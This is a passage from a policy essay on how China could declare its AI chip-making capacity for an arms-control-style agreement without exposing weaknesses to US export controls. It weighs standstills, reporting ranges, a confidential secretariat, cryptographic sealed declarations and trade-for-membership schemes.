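China's response was mild. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that China could have retaliated without announcing anything new, by letting its pause on gallium and germanium controls lapse on 27 November. Instead, it extended the pause three days before that date. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient but added, "We do have many options." A standstill can evidently survive an act that one side considers a breach. But Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027, so China may not always be this patient.

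The suspensions are also too short to protect a declaration. If SMIC takes about eight months to make an AI chip, a two-month standstill would have to be renewed three times to cover the production of one chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its November extension that it can make such changes without prior notice or public comment, so a lapse could come with little warning.

A drawback of a longer standstill for Washington is that China would use the time to stockpile. China stockpiled heavily after a month's notice of the 2024 memory controls, and three years would give it far more time. The United States would also be unable to close loopholes like the one in the foundry rule. Negotiators could partly address these problems by capping Chinese purchases at their past level and exempting the enforcement of existing rules from the standstill.

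China's main risk is that Washington would still have the information after the arrangement ends. This matters little for information about a memory shortage, which might be over in three years, but more for a list of installed machines, since many of them would still be running.

### Totals, ranges and delayed figures

China could also declare less. If its declaration contains nothing useful to a sanctioning state, China doesn't have to trust anybody's promises. The simplest version is a single total, which is fairly safe to disclose but easy to falsify. Reporting figures as ranges or after a delay would be a compromise between a single total and full disclosure.

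Suppose China reports only that it makes between 100,000 and 150,000 chips a month. It could then raise its output from 125,000 to 150,000 without changing its report, and make another 300,000 chips a year. This problem depends on where the range begins and ends. If the agreement capped output at 125,000, a range ending at 125,000 would solve it, because inspectors would need to know only whether China was above the cap.

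China might instead declare its total immediately and its figures for each stage a year later. By then, new production lines might have raised its memory output from 1 million stacks a month to 1.6 million, enough for 200,000 chips. Packaging would now limit output to 180,000 chips. An American official who relied on the old figures and cut China's memory output by 10% would not reduce its chip output, since the remaining 1.44 million stacks would still be enough for 180,000 chips.

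The delay would also help anyone who cheats. China could hide 300,000 chips before anyone had the figures to compare with its total. Daley has a similar worry about AI training. He writes that if monitors discover a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". Hidden chips are a little less urgent, because their owner still has to install and use them, and inspectors might find them in a data centre.

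### A secretariat that reports only compliance

Under this remedy, China would give its full figures to a neutral secretariat. The secretariat's inspectors would check them and tell the other governments only whether the declared total was right and within the limit. In the example, Washington would learn that China makes 125,000 chips a month and that the number had passed inspection. The third premise would no longer matter, because Washington would not have the full figures to misuse. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, both governments would instead receive everything.

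Daley proposes a jointly governed secretariat for monitoring AI training, and sets a condition that would apply equally well to chip plants. The monitoring should be "filterable", meaning the monitors can separate the fact they are checking from everything else they might learn. Both the equipment and the institution have to meet this condition, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He would also limit how long the secretariat keeps data, and test what leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other information.

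Even if the secretariat answers only yes or no, repeated questions could reveal China's memory output to within a narrow range. Suppose Washington can ask whether output is above any figure it chooses. If the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 2 million stacks, each answer can halve the range, and ten answers can narrow it to less than 2,000 stacks. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

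It is also hard to filter what inspectors learn on the factory floor. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty could stay at the edge of a missile plant and examine only vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a pocket, and one lorry could carry a month's worth of hidden chips, so inspectors would have to count chips near the end of the packaging line. If they saw piles of processor dies waiting there and hardly any memory, they would know that memory was scarce. A sealed counter that recorded only finished packages would reveal less, though someone would have to make sure every package went past it.

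Nobody has yet shown that this kind of monitoring can withstand a determined government. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says the work does not establish that a whole system could be filtered. He also points out that safeguards inside the secretariat do not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Washington would object mainly to resting its security on a one-word verdict. The secretariat could partly meet this objection by keeping the details confidential unless it finds a discrepancy above an agreed size, and then releasing the figures for the stage in dispute. Washington would get the details when it most needed them, while honest declarations would stay confidential. But an American accusation alone should not be enough to release the figures, because officials who wanted to see them would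 then have a reason to make accusations.

### Sealed declarations

China could also commit itself to a complete declaration without showing it to anyone. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) worked out how to do this for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but the American air force could also use such a list to choose targets if the talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already explored the idea for warhead stocks, which most states are reluctant to declare.

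The method depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string, for example of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two files that give the same string. To seal the record of one plant:

1. China writes the record and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the result through the hash function.
3. It gives the United States the string and keeps the record.
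4. When it later opens the record, the United States runs it through the same function. If the strings match, China has not changed anything.

The random number is essential because without it, the United States could use a computer to calculate the string for every possible memory figure from zero to 2 million and find the match in seconds. The record can also include a second random number, supplied by the United States, which proves that China prepared the record after receiving that number.

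To open only part of a declaration, China would arrange the strings in a tree. Suppose there are four plants, A to D. China hashes each record, then hashes the strings for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results to produce one final string. At first the United States receives only this final string. To open plant D, China hands over D's record, C's string and the joint string for A and B. The United States can then recalculate the final string and check that it matches the one it received, which proves that D's record was in the original declaration. The United States learns nothing about the other three plants. For 40 plants, China would have to supply at most six strings with each record.

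In the North Korean design, every record belongs to one of 151,200 points on a map. Perhaps 100 to 200 points would contain a site, and the rest have sealed records marked as empty. If the United States suspects a secret site, it can name the point and ask North Korea to show whether it declared one there. Inspectors can wait if it did, but otherwise they go and look. This would be a useful way to challenge the omission of a chip plant, although asking about a location reveals that the United States suspects it.

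A record can have several layers, which China could open at different times. The outer layer might give a plant's output of finished chips, the next its use of memory and dies, and the innermost its spare parts and the makers of its machines. China might never have to open that last layer. Each quarter's declaration can also include the previous quarter's string, so that China cannot later alter its earlier declarations.

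A sealed figure can still be false. China could make 125,000 chips and seal a figure of 100,000, and the calculation would work just as well. The seal is useful because China has to commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Suppose it has to falsify the records of 8 of its 40 plants, and inspectors who open 4 records at random each month can always spot a false one. They have a 61% chance of catching China in the first month and a 94% chance within three. Without the seal, China could correct a record as soon as the inspectors had chosen that plant. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, beginning with sites that are already known, but random choice gives the inspectors more confidence. Neither method would find a 41st plant that China had left out.

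Sealing weakens the first premise, since Washington learns almost nothing until China opens a record. Inspectors have to open some records eventually, and sealing only postpones the damage from those, but they can learn a good deal from a sample, and some checks may not require opening any records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines seals with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that hidden figures satisfy a rule without revealing the figures. China might prove this way that its memory output equals eight stacks for each declared chip plus whatever it put into storage. Washington could then compare components with chips without learning that memory was scarce. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the hidden figures matched what the plants did.

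A government could start disclosing its chip-making capacity without a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could voluntarily limit its missiles and prove it with a protected declaration. Public random numbers would select silos for satellites to photograph, to show that they were empty. Satellite photographs can't show how many chips a plant makes, so this method would work mainly for closed plants. But either government could publish a sealed declaration of its chip capacity at almost no cost and decide later whether to open it.

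### Relief in exchange for disclosure

Washington could relax some controls in exchange for a declaration from China. If this made declaring worthwhile for China, the fourth premise would no longer hold. In the example, a licence to import 100,000 HBM stacks a month would exactly offset a 10% cut in China's own memory output. If China thought a declaration would raise the chance of such a cut by 50 percentage points, a licence for 50,000 stacks a month would offset the expected loss.

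Some people who favour export controls want to keep them as leverage for a treaty limiting AI. They argue that China will agree to limits only if continuing the race looks worse, and that the controls make it look worse by keeping China short of chips. On this view, Washington should give up the controls only as part of that treaty. The controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and easing them now would not win back much trust.

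Their critics reply that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the United States already has a lot of leverage but very little trust from China. They also think lifting a control restores some trust. Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington in November to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

The two sides are closer than they may seem. Most of the leverage comes from existing export controls, while much of the recent damage to trust has come from new ones. Washington could keep the controls it has and stop adding more.

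The London think tank Chatham House doubts that the leverage will last. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread and that developers are learning to do more with fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. It adds that how fast a country can put AI to use is increasingly what matters. American policy is also inconsistent. The Trump administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, with a 25% tariff, while Congress was trying to tighten controls.

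If Chatham House is right, the United States should trade the controls soon, before they lose more of their value. But Chatham House may underestimate the importance of hardware, because clever programming would have to close a large gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's.

Remote access to advanced chips may now be the most useful concession Washington can offer. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. The November rule gave Washington control over much of that rented computing power. Washington could end a rental at short notice if China stopped declaring its chip-making capacity, but it could not recall a chipmaking machine, which might run for many years.

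China would be making a permanent disclosure in exchange for relief from export controls that Washington could withdraw at any time. Both sides could reduce the risk by going in small steps. China might open one layer of a sealed declaration for each round of relief, starting with its total chip-making capacity and ending with the details of its machines.

Some American officials may not want a deal on any terms. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very good security for AI models kept the United States in the lead. Anyone who expects this to work would see easing export controls on China as a concession that gets the United States nothing in return.

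### Trade for members and denial for outsiders

The last remedy would let countries that joined an agreement and complied with it trade with each other, and would apply the export controls only to everyone else. China could then declare its capacity as a member without expecting the other members to use the declaration against it. This remedy targets the second premise as well as the fourth.

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has different rules for different goods:

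| Goods | Sales within or between member countries | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the executive council agrees unanimously | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and equipment | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rule in the second row also covers sales within a country. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block sales inside the other, such as a Chinese toolmaker's sales to SMIC or an American toolmaker's sales to Intel. Denial would become mutual instead of one-sided, but it would still suit the United States better because the American side starts far ahead. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which would make it harder for China to catch up.

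*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that builds more directly on the existing controls. Only countries that complied with a new international AI agency's safeguards could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield presents this as a possible way for China to gain access to advanced chips, which it could not buy at all at the time. But Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because China objects to the chip controls and partly because the allies fear Chinese spying.

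Belfield also warns that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains, would divide countries into those allowed to have the chips and those that are not, and could worsen relations with China. In 2024 Belfield estimated that China was years or even decades from self-sufficiency. Since China has bought few of the H200s it is now allowed to buy, an offer of chips is probably less attractive than it was then.

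The more serious danger is that a country joins, builds up its plants with imported equipment and then leaves. In the example, China lacks only memory. If it could import enough equipment to match its packaging capacity, it could make 180,000 chips a month, 55,000 more than before. A cap on production might keep the new lines idle while China was a member, but after leaving it could run them and make an extra 660,000 chips a year.

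The draft has the council consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves any equipment. The council cannot judge that risk without knowing what limits China's output of AI chips. In the example, new lithography machines would add no AI chips, while new memory equipment would add a lot. The American member would therefore have to find out that China was short of memory, which is what China wanted to hide. Members could also require a long notice period for withdrawal and stop supplying parts to any country that left. Losing the parts would gradually reduce that country's output, unless it had hoarded spares.

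### How the remedies affect each other

The remedies differ in what they would let Washington learn about the 125,000 chips, and in what China could still hide.

| Remedy | What Washington would learn | What China could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Use limit or standstill | All the declared figures, including the memory shortage | Chips from a secret supply chain |
| Total only | 125,000 chips, if China is honest | 25,000 chips a month, by changing one number |
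| Range of 100,000 to 150,000 | That output is in the range | Any increase up to 150,000 |
| Total now, other figures in a year | 125,000 chips, and later an old memory shortage | 300,000 chips before the check begins |
| Secretariat | 125,000 chips and a verdict | Whatever the secretariat misses |
| Sealed declaration | The contents of the opened records | A plant it left out |
| Relief for disclosure | Whatever it has paid for | Lies in the parts still closed |
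| Membership | The memory shortage, through decisions on equipment | Plans to leave |

Some remedies work much better together. A standstill would largely replace a use limit, because nobody has to ask why BIS tightened a control if it may not tighten any. The use limit would still matter for licence decisions and after the standstill ends. Sealing makes delayed figures more reliable, since China would have to commit to them at the time and could not use the year's delay to invent a consistent story. Sealing would also let a secretariat choose records at random without receiving all of them.

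Other terms conflict with each other. Relief from export controls works only if the United States can withdraw it, and Daley suggests suspending market access as one penalty for violations. A standstill on controls would therefore have to let the United States restore a suspended control if China stops declaring its chip-making capacity, but not add a new one. The two governments would need to agree in advance on who decides whether China has stopped.

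A standstill on new export controls also conflicts with denying access to outsiders, which may require new controls on third countries. One option in the notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It is to ban non-members from renting AI chips in member countries. China objected to the remote-access rule even though it partly targeted third countries. Negotiators would have to decide whether a rule that names another country but mainly affects Chinese customers counts as a new control under the standstill.

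Membership is hard to combine with a silent secretariat, because a council that approves equipment needs to know the capacity of each stage. The secretariat could advise the council on each sale without giving reasons, but refusing memory equipment while approving lithography machines would make the reasons fairly obvious. Offering memory as relief has a similar problem. If China accepted a licence for HBM but turned down one for processor dies, Washington would learn which one China needed before reading any declaration.
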